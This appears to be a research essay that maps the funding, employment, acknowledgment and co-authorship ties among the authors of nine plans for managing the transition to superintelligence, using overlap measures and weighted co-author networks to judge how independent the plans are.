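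The organisations behind the plans are more involved as teachers and recruiters. MATS draws mentors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and the AI Futures Project, which together account for five of the nine plans if Amodei's essay counts as Anthropic's. It also draws them from Redwood Research, where Ryan Greenblatt works. Naci Cankaya, whose testimonial appears on the MATS home page, now works at MIRI. Laboratories and the people who want to stop them therefore recruit from the same pool. This doesn't show that the writers of any two plans met through MATS, because a mentor from DeepMind may have had nothing to do with DeepMind's plan.

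Horizon matters more for the plans' readers than for their authors. A treaty or a licensing agency needs officials who understand the case for it, and Horizon trains people who may have to judge that case.

### Grants and investments

Open Philanthropy gave Horizon its first $2.9 million, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Good Ventures, another foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, added $11.8 million in 2023. Open Philanthropy also gave RAND $16 million that year for work on the potential risks of advanced AI, according to a letter from Senator Ted Cruz that the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published. Cruz's footnotes cite a grant called "Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research", so some of this money probably paid for fellowships like the one the AI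 Futures Project recommends.

Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported that Redwood Research runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving has also made grants to MIRI and to Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety. Redwood staff signed a plan for a ten-year delay, MIRI staff signed one for a halt, and Center for AI Safety staff signed one for deterrence. Because the funder supported organisations with such different plans, it is unlikely to have dictated their conclusions.

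Open Philanthropy may still have favoured the premise all three plans share, that superintelligence could arrive soon and go catastrophically wrong. A funder worried about AI risk has an obvious reason to support people who think so. A shared funder is therefore stronger evidence about the plans' premises than about their recommendations, but it is limited evidence even about the premises, because a grant to an employer pays for much besides one document.

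Dates matter for grants as they do for jobs. The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, a hostile account in a student newspaper, traces the backers of a July 2026 open letter in which 1,300 employees of AI laboratories called for a slowdown. Page Hedley leads one of the groups that helped organise the letter, and the article links him to the FTX Future Fund through Longview Philanthropy, which received $17.9 million from the fund. But Hedley worked at Longview from 2024 to 2025, more than a year after FTX collapsed and the fund dissolved. That he joined an organisation the fund had once supported is very weak evidence of who influenced him.

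The Review also reports that the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn started, currently funds Encode AI, the other group behind the letter. The Review's other evidence includes an Effective Altruism Forum account and a 2016 conference talk, but many people with no part in any campaign could have a similar record.

The FTX Future Fund is linked more directly to the nine plans because Aschenbrenner worked there. He worked on grantmaking, so he encountered applicants' plans and arguments.

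Some ties are investments. Vollmer helps to manage Macroscopic Ventures, a venture fund and philanthropic foundation that bought an early stake in Anthropic. Scott Alexander mentioned this on Astral Codex Ten when *AI 2027* came out, and he put Anthropic's value at $60 billion. So a senior member of the forecasting group had a professional interest in Amodei's company. The money went from Macroscopic to Anthropic and gave Anthropic no hold over the forecast. The tie between the plans is weak, but readers should know about it because a widely read forecast of very fast progress could raise the value of AI shares.

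This kind of tie may soon become much more common. Stan reported that the next wave of AI safety funding, which she put at $40 billion a year, depends on two stock-market listings by AI companies. If that money arrives, groups that want to slow the laboratories down will depend on the laboratories' share prices for much of their income. Nobody knows whether this would soften their advice.

### The reporting on Horizon and RAND

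In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Washington. Lazzaro (2023) summarised the findings in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*. Three senators were helping Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, prepare AI legislation, and each had a funded fellow working on AI or a related subject. Another fellow had come to Senator Richard Blumenthal's office directly from OpenAI. Others worked in the departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security. Critics told Politico that the fellows would draw Congress toward long-term risks and away from rules that would constrain AI companies sooner.

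Politico established who paid the fellows and where they worked, but a placement does not prove that a fellow changed a law. The arrangement was legal, because the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets non-profits pay the salaries of people working in Congress or federal agencies. Lazzaro's description of the influence as covert seems too strong, at least for the later years, because by June 2024 Horizon listed its fellows on a public page, which Cruz cited in his letter.

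Horizon told the Washington Examiner that it takes no policy positions and that each fellow's host decides what the fellow works on. It says it doesn't screen applicants for ideology. The newspaper counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. Many of Horizon's funders and staff have ties to effective altruism, the movement to do the most good by careful reasoning, but a source close to Horizon said some fellows were sceptical of it. The source was anonymous, but some fellows have published essays against apocalyptic arguments about AI.

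The Examiner came closer than Politico to showing an effect on policy. Horizon's own profiles describe two fellows who worked on export controls for advanced technology, one at the House Foreign Affairs Committee and one at the Bureau of Industry and Security. Both received offers to stay in government. Senator Jim Banks, who had hosted a fellow, later introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give American customers priority over foreign ones for the best chips. His office didn't respond when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill.

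Several of the nine plans rely on control of chips, so a fellow who strengthened that control in law would matter to all of those plans. But national-security hawks favour export controls for their own reasons, and Banks could easily have arrived at the bill without a fellow's help. The bill also doesn't fit well with the complaint that fellows serve the AI industry, because Nvidia and other chip sellers would lose foreign orders, though American companies that train models would get chips sooner.

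Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called the fellowships a conflict of interest because the funder has a stake in the policies that fellows work on. That objection holds even if every fellow is honest, but Congress has few neutral experts to use instead. Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap* describes company briefings substituting for missing technical staff. It puts the previous year's lobbying spending at $26 million for Meta, $16.5 million for Google, and $6 million for Anthropic and OpenAI combined. Competition among programmes is a more promising remedy. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, already runs a Conservative AI Policy Fellowship for congressional and administration staff.

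In December 2023, Politico reported on RAND's involvement in President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, particularly the section that required developers of powerful models to report their training and safety tests to the government. Politico reported that RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, had told an internal meeting that RAND's analyses informed "a key executive action" expected the following week. A RAND spokesperson later described the work as initial recommendations for some provisions. The two accounts are compatible, since recommendations can be written as draft text.

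Several other outlets repeated the story. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023) and The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* both attribute their accounts to Politico, so they add no further evidence.

Cruz's letter of September 2024 also relies on Politico, but adds that the order contained all six recommendations that Jeff Alstott, who led a RAND centre on technology and security, had made to a Senate subcommittee in September 2023. The overlap could mean that RAND shaped the order, or that RAND proposed what officials already intended.

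The letter is partisan, and some of its claims are weak. Cruz called Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of Anthropic and OpenAI, although its money came from Moskovitz. He also wrote that Matheny was a member of the trust that oversees Anthropic, citing a year-old press release. If Matheny held that seat while RAND was drafting, it was a serious conflict of interest and one of the closest links between a laboratory and the order.

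By September 2026 the funding network had become a political target. In *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, Forlini (2026) quoted the Department of War's slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" and a Pentagon official who called the movement's ideology "dangerous". In *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, published the same month, Crozier (2026) traced organisations that warn about AI to backers close to Anthropic. These funding ties do not show that the organisations are wrong about AI.

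### A study of the field's culture

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) studied the whole system that the journalists had reported in pieces. They asked how people concerned with AI safety build and maintain a community through social, intellectual and organisational practices, and examined four areas: web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions.

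They conclude that several overlapping groups, drawn together by effective altruism and concern about human extinction, have merged into one "epistemic community", which shares values and ways of producing knowledge. In their account, recruiting and research reinforce each other. Newcomers find reading lists and career plans on forums, then write research that members discuss there. Members who take jobs in companies, universities and policy organisations carry the ideas with them. The FTX Future Fund sped this up in 2022 with large grants, and the community outlasted the fund.

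*AI 2027* is a forecast from people with roots in the same forums and programmes. The AI Futures Project also runs a small prize scheme that rewards disagreement. It offers $100 to anyone who finds an error, at least $250 to anyone who changes its mind on an important forecast, and $2,500 for a good alternative scenario. The prizes show that the community is not closed to criticism, but the critics most likely to hear of them are people who already read the project's work.

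The study describes how the community works but doesn't measure how much its members agree. Ahmed and her colleagues studied one community in depth and left out parallel ones, such as researchers who work on AI's present harms. They therefore can't show that AI safety is more inward-looking than other young fields, many of which also have their own journals, funders and summer schools. AI safety may be unusual in how much of it grew up outside universities, as Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues. Academic fields can be just as inward-looking, but their reviewers don't usually depend on the same few donors.

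### Funding people who already agree

Funders, like employers, can persuade people or pick those who already agree. The resulting plans look alike either way, but they differ as evidence.

Suppose 100 researchers study AI separately and 30 of them conclude that superintelligence is near. A funder supports ten of the 30, and all ten publish plans based on that premise, although 70% of the researchers disagree with it. Each author reached the premise alone, so their errors may well be independent. But the plans all agree because the funder chose only researchers who accept the premise, and a reader who never hears from the other 70 will be far too confident in it.

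Now suppose the funder picks ten researchers at random. Three already think superintelligence is near, and a report the funder commissioned persuades the other seven. The ten plans agree again, but if the report is wrong, seven of them are wrong for the same reason.

Open Philanthropy could have both selected people who were already worried about AI and influenced their views. It gave grants to such people and published its own staff's reports on the subject. Forlini's account of effective altruists suggests that selection matters a great deal, since many joined AI companies because they already believed that AI could do great good or great harm. Ahmed and her colleagues open with an imagined student for whom the two processes are hard to separate. The student joins a group because of an existing interest in ethics, and the group's reading then leads to a career in AI.

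MATS's new central review could help show whether the programme changes participants' views or attracts people who already agree. Judging all applicants by one standard lets MATS compare those it only just accepted with those it only just rejected. If both groups held similar views when they applied but different views two years later, the programme probably changed some minds. If their views stayed alike, the agreement among alumni probably came from who applied. The alumni survey can't be used to test this because it didn't include rejected applicants.

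## Who is thanked in each plan

An acknowledgment names someone who read or discussed a particular plan, whereas two authors can share an employer or a funder without ever discussing each other's work. Information scientists have long used acknowledgments to find help that bylines leave out. Blaise Cronin, who studied acknowledgments for decades, treated the people thanked in academic papers as hidden collaborators, some of whom had shaped the argument. Michael Rose and Co-Pierre Georg later used about 5,000 acknowledgments from papers in financial economics to map informal collaboration in that field.

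The same method works for transition plans, on a much smaller scale. An acknowledgment tie links a plan to a person it thanks for ideas or comments. If two plans thank the same person, or one plan thanks someone who wrote the other, ideas could have passed between them. The comparison below uses the acknowledgment lists in three of the nine plans (*AI 2027*, *Situational Awareness* and MIRI's *An International Agreement*), so it can't show any readers that the other six have in common.

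### The three lists

*AI 2027* has by far the longest list. The AI Futures Project thanks 79 reviewers by name, including Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner who warns of catastrophe from AI, and Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board. The list also includes Ajeya Cotra, Joe Carlsmith and Holden Karnofsky, who had all helped form Open Philanthropy's thinking on AI. Employment records don't show this link between that thinking and the forecast. Another reviewer, Neel Nanda, signed Google DeepMind's paper, which came out the same month.

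The project credits other people separately, by contribution. Besides crediting Thiergart and Abecassis for early ideas, it lists Nikola Jurkovic as a co-author of the forecast of when AI would become superhuman at coding, and thanks Jason Hausenloy for help with various parts of the process. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, supplied independent forecasts through four named people. Jurkovic and one of the four, Tolga Bilge, are also among the 79 reviewers, so a simple total of the credits would count them twice.

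In MIRI's plan, Scher and colleagues thank ten people "and numerous others" for feedback on earlier versions. The ten are Rob Bensinger, Malo Bourgon, Naci Cankaya, Oscar Delaney, Mitch Howe, Daniel Kokotajlo, Thomas Larsen, Robi Rahman, Joseph Rogero and Nate Soares. Several were colleagues of the drafters, including Soares, MIRI's president, and Bourgon, its chief executive. Scher and colleagues thanked the same ten people in the 2026 conference version, although they had updated at least one data source as late as May of that year.

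Aschenbrenner thanks nine people for "formative discussions" rather than comments on a draft: Avital Balwit, James Bradbury, Collin Burns, Sholto Douglas, Holden Karnofsky, Jan Leike, Dwarkesh Patel, Carl Shulman and Ilya Sutskever. He also dedicates the essays to Sutskever, who led OpenAI's Superalignment team with Leike when Aschenbrenner worked on it. These acknowledgements support the view of Goldman's anonymous sources that many of his ideas were already circulating inside the laboratories. At least three of the nine, Balwit, Leike and Karnofsky, have worked for Anthropic, though Karnofsky joined after the essays came out.

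Aschenbrenner thanks his draft readers separately, only as "many friends", so the nine people he names are those who influenced his thinking before or while he wrote. MIRI names ten people who criticised a draft. Aschenbrenner's kind of list is more useful for tracing where a plan's premises came from, because premises are usually settled by the time a draft goes out for comment.

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, lists no acknowledgments in its table of contents. Even a plan with no acknowledgments may have had many readers before publication, so the missing entry doesn't show how independently the team worked.

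### How much the lists overlap

The overlap coefficient and the Jaccard index are two common measures of how similar two lists are. The overlap coefficient is the number of shared names divided by the length of the shorter list. The Jaccard index is the number of shared names divided by the number of distinct names across the two lists. Both range from 0, when no names are shared, to 1. The Jaccard index reaches 1 only if the lists are identical, while the overlap coefficient reaches 1 whenever the longer list contains every name on the shorter one.

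Rogero, Bourgon and Delaney are among both *AI 2027*'s 79 reviewers and the ten people MIRI thanks. The overlap coefficient is 3/10, or 0.30. The two lists contain 86 different people (79 + 10 − 3), so the Jaccard index is 3/86, or about 0.035.

| Pair of plans | Names on each list | Shared names | Overlap coefficient | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* and *An International Agreement* | 79 and 10 | 3 | 0.30 | 0.035 |
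| *AI 2027* and *Situational Awareness* | 79 and 9 | 2 | 0.22 | 0.023 |
| *An International Agreement* and *Situational Awareness* | 10 and 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two measures differ so much mainly because the AI Futures Project named so many people in *AI 2027*. Even if all ten of MIRI's readers had also reviewed *AI 2027*, the Jaccard index would be only 10 divided by 79, or about 0.13, while the overlap coefficient would be 1. Two lists of ten with three names in common would have the same overlap coefficient as the real pair, 0.30, but a Jaccard index of 0.18.

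The overlap coefficient is the better choice here because it measures how much of the smaller group of advisers also appears in the larger one. But it is a crude measure on lists this short. One more shared name would raise the figure for *AI 2027* and MIRI from 0.30 to 0.40, and the drafters could have included or left out a name simply because they remembered or forgot it.

Neither measure accounts for chance overlap. If two teams picked their readers at random from the same pool, the expected number of shared names would be the length of one list times the length of the other, divided by the size of the pool. With a pool of 300 people, lists of 79 and 10 would share 2.6 names on average, lists of 79 and 9 would share 2.4, and lists of 10 and 9 would share 0.3. The actual numbers are 3, 2 and 0, close to what chance would produce with a pool of that size.

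With a pool of 3,000, the expected number of names shared by *AI 2027* and MIRI falls to about 0.26, and three or more would turn up only about once in 500 tries. Whether the overlap is surprising therefore depends on the size of the pool, which nobody knows. Aschenbrenner wrote that "perhaps a few hundred people" understood what was coming, most of them in San Francisco and the laboratories. Scher and colleagues estimate that thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to research toward superintelligence, but most of them would never be asked to comment on a policy proposal, so the number of plausible reviewers is probably closer to a few hundred.

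If so, three shared readers are a sign that both teams looked for advice in the same small community, not that they had a special relationship. That is a reason to expect shared errors even between plans whose authors never met. By the same calculation, the zero in the table is no evidence that Aschenbrenner and MIRI drew on separate communities, because two lists of ten and nine names drawn at random from the same 300 people would have nobody in common about 73% of the time.

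Authors ask people they know, so reviewers are not chosen at random. Two of the three shared names, Bourgon and Rogero, worked at MIRI, so their presence on MIRI's own list is unsurprising. It is more informative that they also reviewed *AI 2027*. Delaney is the only outsider whom both teams consulted.

Shulman and Karnofsky, the two people thanked by both *AI 2027* and Aschenbrenner, are more interesting as possible common sources. Shulman co-wrote a model of AI races in 2016, years before any of the plans, and Karnofsky had directed a large share of the field's funding. Both talked with Aschenbrenner about the ideas behind his plan for winning the AI race, and later reviewed *AI 2027*, a forecast in which the race can end in catastrophe. They could have brought the same view of AI timelines to both projects. No published record shows what they said to either, though, and the *AI 2027* team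 had already done much of its thinking before anyone reviewed the text.

### MIRI and the AI Futures Project

Comparing lists of readers misses the most direct ties, because authors don't thank themselves. Kokotajlo and Larsen are on MIRI's list but aren't among *AI 2027*'s reviewers, because they wrote it. Abecassis is missing from MIRI's list for the same reason.

Counting everyone each plan names, whether as an author or as a helper of any kind, removes this blind spot. *AI 2027* names 94 people and *An International Agreement* names 14. Six people appear in both: Abecassis, Kokotajlo, Larsen, Rogero, Bourgon and Delaney. The overlap coefficient rises from 0.30 to 0.43, and the Jaccard index from 0.035 to 0.059. For *Situational Awareness*, the number of people shared with *AI 2027* stays at two and the overlap coefficient falls to 0.17, because Aschenbrenner and the two people he thanks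 for graphics and publishing help have no part in *AI 2027*.

Staff at MIRI and the AI Futures Project commented on each other's documents before publication. Thiergart and Abecassis contributed to *AI 2027* while its authors were still working out the story, and Bourgon and Rogero reviewed the text before it appeared in April 2025. Seven months later, Abecassis and three colleagues published the draft treaty and thanked Kokotajlo and Larsen, who had once worked at MIRI. Reviewers are less likely to catch a mistake they make themselves, and each team's reviewers included people who had helped write or shape the other team's document.

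At least one estimate in the treaty comes from the forecast. Scher and colleagues attribute their dates for the automation of AI research, 2028 to 2033, to "independent experts", citing the timelines forecast that Lifland, Jurkovic and FutureSearch prepared for *AI 2027*. These forecasters were independent of the AI companies, and FutureSearch's were also independent of the AI Futures Project's staff. But their estimate is not independent of *AI 2027*, so the short timelines in the two documents don't count as two separate sources.

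This doesn't prove that the personal contact mattered. The timelines forecast was on a public website, so MIRI's staff could have cited it without knowing anyone at the AI Futures Project. The case for the treaty also doesn't depend much on those dates, because its drafters argue that governments should set conservative limits precisely because nobody can predict when dangerous capabilities will arrive.

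The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues may in turn have influenced Plan A, which was published eight months later. The treaty would have a coalition locate existing AI chips, track new ones and monitor how their owners use them. Plan A has a similar scheme. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the United States and China would jointly control the supply of new chips, find the existing ones and move them all into datacentres that both sides can audit. Kokotajlo and Larsen had read a draft of the treaty by the time Plan A was published, so they could have borrowed the scheme from it.

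A common source is at least as likely. Mauricio Baker and Miles Brundage, who both reviewed *AI 2027*, co-wrote a 2025 paper on verifying international AI agreements, and the treaty's drafters cite it. They also cite work on governable chips by Tim Fist, another reviewer of the forecast. Both teams therefore had access to the same specialists, in person or through their papers. If those specialists were too optimistic about how well governments can track chips, both plans probably would be too.

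### Websites, rewriting and other production work

Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the forum LessWrong, worked on both of the AI Futures Project's scenarios, *AI 2027* and Plan A. Oliver Habryka, Rafe Kennedy and Raymond Arnold designed and built the *AI 2027* website. In a comment on the project's announcement of Plan A, a Lightcone employee wrote that they had spent many months on the scenario and that two colleagues had spent longer.

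Lightcone has also worked for MIRI's side of the argument. *Lightcone Infrastructure*, a page in an online archive of Astral Codex Ten posts, quotes a fundraising notice saying that the group designed the website for "Eliezer and Nate's book", *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The treaty's drafters open their introduction with the book's central claim. Lightcone has therefore helped present a forecast, a plan for a ten-year delay and the best-known argument for a halt.

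Website design is weak evidence of a shared lineage, because a designer usually arrives after the authors have chosen their premises and can work for clients with different views. The Lightcone employee called Plan A a "truly tremendous contribution" but said it was only the best plan anyone had written up in such detail, not the best he or she had seen. Design can still affect which parts of a scenario readers notice, and months of work alongside the authors would give designers many chances to argue with them. Lightcone's work is better evidence that the plans reach the public through the same few people, which may help explain why some plans become better known than others.

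Credits for writing can be incomplete too. Scott Alexander was a listed co-author of *AI 2027*, and he says in his Astral Codex Ten post that Plan A also contains some of his writing, though less. He and the team decided to leave him off the byline, partly so that he could discuss the plan freely without causing the project bad publicity. Four people are therefore named on both bylines, but at least five wrote parts of both scenarios.

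Credits that list who did what are more informative than bylines or lists of thanks. Hamamoto (2026) summarised the credits on Plan A's website in *What Is AI 2040?*, an article for a Japanese consultancy's blog. Larsen started the project and had the final say on its content. Kokotajlo supplied many of the core ideas and wrote much of the main scenario. Dean led the research on verification and the modelling of computing power and the economy, and Halstead modelled covert AI projects. Lifland managed the project and wrote several supplements. Hamamoto's article is second-hand and produced with the help of AI, but he says a person checked it against the primary sources.

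These roles affect how much some ties matter. Press coverage of Plan A tends to lead with Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, but if Larsen made the final decisions, his connection with MIRI matters more than a reader of that coverage would expect. A search for the source of a possible error in Plan A's verification scheme should start with the people who advised Dean, and a list that didn't separate names by role would not identify them.

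### What thanks can prove

MIRI's drafters note that the people they thank "do not necessarily endorse the views expressed here". Such notes are routine, but later events support this one. Kokotajlo and Larsen commented on MIRI's treaty, which would make research toward superintelligence illegal, and then published Plan A, under which, as Hamamoto describes it, companies would make almost all AI research visible to everyone. Plan A expresses sympathy for a halt and says that one might even be better than its own proposal, but rejects the option because a halt would plausibly collapse into another race within a decade or so.

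*AI 2027*'s reviewers also include outright sceptics such as Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has argued for years that deep learning, the method behind current AI, will run into its limits. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner cites him as a critic who was proved wrong when newer models overcame the obstacles he had predicted. Counting thanks as agreement would put Marcus among the forecast's supporters and make him look closer to its authors than Aschenbrenner, who shares their central premise about automated research.

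Other reviewers had published alternatives. Samuel Hammond wrote *AI and Leviathan*, which the AI Futures Project cites as a rival scenario good enough to earn its prize. Brundage had proposed a joint international AI laboratory modelled on CERN, the European physics centre, and Hausenloy had co-written a similar proposal in 2023. No plan in the sample mainly recommends a joint project of this kind, so the people who helped with *AI 2027* held a wider range of views than the nine plans contain. A long list of thanks can therefore be a sign that authors looked for disagreement, but it doesn't show whether they acted on what they heard.

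*AI 2027* names only reviewers who agreed to appear, so they are also not a random sample of the hundreds who read it. Laboratory employees, government officials, and critics who didn't want to lend the forecast credibility might well have declined. The published list probably underrepresents all three groups.

The missing names could greatly change the overlap with MIRI. If 300 people reviewed *AI 2027*, about one in four agreed to be named. Two of the ten people on MIRI's list wrote *AI 2027*, which leaves eight who could have reviewed it. If all eight did, and agreed to be named at the same rate, about two would appear on the published list, which in fact includes three. The published names are therefore consistent with three to eight shared reviewers, so the overlap coefficient of 0.30 is best read as a minimum.

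A name alone may not identify the person thanked. *AI 2027*'s list includes a Sam Bowman, a name shared by an AI safety researcher at Anthropic and a British economics writer who edits the magazine *Works in Progress*. The page doesn't specify which. If it is the researcher, he is another link between the forecast and Amodei's company. Lists this short can be checked by hand, but a program that matched names across thousands of acknowledgments would create false ties and miss real ones.

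Even a complete and accurate list would not show what each reader changed. One reviewer may have corrected a spelling mistake and another may have persuaded the authors to move a date by three years, yet both get the same thanks. The AI Futures Project comes closest to distinguishing such contributions by thanking Thiergart and Abecassis specifically for early ideas, which is why that tie deserves more weight than a tie to anyone among the 79 names on its general list. A dated record of edits, with the comment that prompted each one, would show what each reviewer changed. Plan A has a public changelog, in which Hamamoto found corrections from as late as 23 September 2026, but those were made after publication, and most of a reviewer's influence comes before that.

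## Who has written papers together

Joint authorship is stronger evidence of contact than an acknowledgment, because co-authors publicly answer for the same text. The AI Futures Project's two scenarios overlap heavily in authorship. Outside that group, joint papers connect the writers of rival plans much less than the field's most famous bylines suggest.

### From *AI 2027* to Plan A

Kokotajlo, Larsen, Lifland and Dean wrote Plan A with Brendan Halstead and Ryan Greenblatt, who weren't on the byline of *AI 2027*. When the AI Futures Project released Plan A, it said it had spent most of its time for a year on the scenario, so the co-authors, at least those on staff, had long been in daily contact.

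Halstead was helping to make the AI Futures Project's forecasts about six months before he co-signed a plan that depends on them. The project's blog lists him, with Kokotajlo, Lifland and Alex Kastner, as an author of the December 2025 update to its model of AI timelines. A month later he, Kokotajlo and Lifland explained how their forecasts had changed since *AI 2027*.

Greenblatt reviewed *AI 2027* as an outsider from Redwood Research, then helped to write its successor. In 2025 he could tell the team that a premise was wrong without defending his own text. By July 2026 he shared responsibility for a plan with much the same premises, so his approval of them no longer counts as an outside check. Teams naturally recruit their best critics, and doing so may well have improved the plan, but it also leaves fewer independent reviewers.

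Larsen and Greenblatt had also co-authored *When AI Builds AI*, a report by Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) on a workshop about automating AI research. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University published it in January 2026. Samuel Albanie, who signed Google DeepMind's plan, is another of its 14 authors. This ties Plan A directly to a laboratory's plan, but the tie is probably weak, because six of the 14 organised the workshop or led the drafting, and none of these three was among them.

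### Rivals on the same byline

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) ask whether AI systems that do AI research could compress years of progress into months. The paper's 22 authors include the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, and employees of three competing companies: OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark and Microsoft's chief scientific officer Eric Horvitz. These three signed in a personal capacity, according to the Greek outlet InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026).

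None of the plans' 19 individual authors signed the paper, but it has several looser links to the plans. Chan and colleagues thank Greenblatt for feedback, and two of the signatories, Bengio and Samuel Hammond, had reviewed *AI 2027*. The paper cites *AI 2027*, Plan A and *Superintelligence Strategy*. It cites the last two together on whether states should deter each other from scaling up automated research, although Plan A recommends a negotiated slowdown and *Superintelligence Strategy* a standing threat of sabotage. It also suggests placing auditors inside AI companies, which is Amodei's first step. GovAI, where Alan Chan works, dates the paper to 28 September 2026, too late to have influenced Amodei's essay, though Chan and colleagues could already have been discussing the subject for months.

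The paper examines whether automated research will greatly speed up AI progress, as most of the nine plans assume. Much of its case depends on r, the returns to research effort. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, because the automated workforce grows fast enough to outpace diminishing returns, and slows if r is below 1. Chan and colleagues take their estimates from Anson Ho and his co-author Whitfill, who found central values between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI. At those values, with no other bottleneck, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about 18 months of full automation.

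The 22 signatories all rely on the same estimates of r, so their signatures do not represent 22 separate inquiries into this premise. They also thank Ho for comments on the paper. Much of the paper's evidence on how far automation has gone consists of figures that Anthropic and OpenAI published about themselves, some of them in a report that Clark co-wrote. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the finding on diminishing returns comes from limited data and stylised models. They add that a software-driven explosion looks impossible if experiments need proportionally more computing power as training runs grow, and nobody yet knows whether they do.

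An older paper, *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), has 33 authors, including Eric Schmidt, Bengio, the sceptic Gary Marcus, Jaan Tallinn, and Max Tegmark, a physicist who has campaigned for a pause in AI development. Only Hendrycks and Schmidt are among the 19 plan authors, and they had already written *Superintelligence Strategy* together, so the paper adds no direct tie between rival plans. Co-authorship here is also limited evidence of wider agreement, since people who agree on what AGI means can disagree about when it will arrive and what to do about it.

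### Counting long bylines

Bengio and the computer scientist Dawn Song co-wrote both papers. In a network linking every pair of co-authors, Hendrycks would therefore be two steps from Pachocki and Clark, which would make it look as if the deterrence plan and the leading laboratories came from the same group of people.

It would also let these two papers dominate the network. One has 22 authors, which makes 231 pairs, and the other has 33, which makes 528. Together they would create 758 ties, because Bengio and Song are on both papers and their pair counts once. The seven plans with individual authors create only 31 ties in total.

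The physicist Mark Newman found the same problem in databases of scientific papers (*Scientific collaboration networks. II*, 2001). When he ranked scientists by their average distance from everyone else in the network, experimentalists always came out on top. This didn't necessarily mean they were better connected, because they publish in large groups whose members may hardly know each other. A physics paper with 1,000 authors contains 499,500 pairs of co-authors, and it is unlikely that every pair knows each other.

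His solution was to give each pair on a paper with n authors a weight of 1/(n − 1), then add up the weights from all the papers the pair wrote together. This assumes that each author divides their time equally among the n − 1 others. Each paper then adds exactly 1 to the total strength of each author's ties, however many people signed it.

| Document | Names on the byline | Weight of each pair | Authors of the nine plans |
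|---|---|---|---|
| *Superintelligence Strategy* | 3 | 0.500 | All three |
| *AI 2027* | 5 | 0.250 | All five |
| *AI 2040: Plan A* | 6 | 0.200 | All six |
| *When AI Builds AI* | 14 | 0.077 | Larsen, Greenblatt, Albanie |
| *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* | 22 | 0.048 | None |
| *A Definition of AGI* | 33 | 0.031 | Hendrycks, Schmidt |

Kokotajlo and Lifland get 0.25 for *AI 2027* and 0.20 for Plan A. Their total of 0.45 is more than nine times the 0.048 for Pachocki and Clark. Adding the two timelines posts they wrote with Halstead, which have four and three authors, would raise their total to about 1.28. Leaving out blog posts would therefore understate their tie by more than half.

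Pairs of co-authors get very little weight when the byline is very long. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Chan and colleagues cite, has about 90 authors. They include Tom Davidson, who models intelligence explosions, and Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who doubt that such an explosion will produce superintelligence. Each pair gets about 0.011, which seems right for people who may have contributed to different chapters.

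The weighting can also make a real collaboration look trivial. Scher, lead author of MIRI's treaty, and Miles Brundage, who reviewed *AI 2027*, co-wrote a 2025 report from Oxford on verifying international AI agreements with 25 other people. Their pair gets 0.038, which is far too low if they drafted a section together and too high if they never spoke. Anyone tracing the origin of the treaty's verification scheme would have to ask them whether they worked together.

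Newman also traced the shortest chain of co-authors between two colleagues who both studied social networks, and found that it ran partly through papers on other subjects. He took this as a good sign, because it meant the two had probably come from different scientific "camps" and were more likely to express independent opinions. The chain from Hendrycks to Pachocki lacks this sign, since both papers in it are about advanced AI. Newman offered his idea as a presumption and didn't test it, so the chain is only a reason to suspect that their opinions aren't independent.

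### Safety and ethics as separate research communities

The nine plans all concern catastrophic risk, so a network of their authors can't show which researchers are missing. In *Mind the Gap!*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) compared AI safety, which they describe as centred on control and existential risk, with AI ethics, which centres on present harms such as biased decisions.

Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025. Four of the conferences cover machine learning in general, five cover language processing, and three specialise in safety or ethics. They kept papers that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords. The keywords let in many irrelevant papers, so they had a language model read the titles and abstracts and reject papers whose main topic was neither safety nor ethics. That left 6,442 papers by 20,690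 people. In a sample of 120, the model's decisions closely matched those of two human annotators.

They then labelled the papers by keyword. Papers that matched only safety terms were pure safety (2,874 papers), those that matched only ethics terms were pure ethics (2,959), and the other 609 were mixed. They labelled authors in the same way, using all of each author's papers, and dropped anyone with only one paper. Of the remaining 4,564 authors, 1,233 were pure safety, 1,003 were pure ethics and 2,328 were mixed. The labels are rough, partly because some keywords overlap. "AI transparency" is a safety keyword and "transparency" is an ethics keyword, so a safety paper can match an ethics term by accident.

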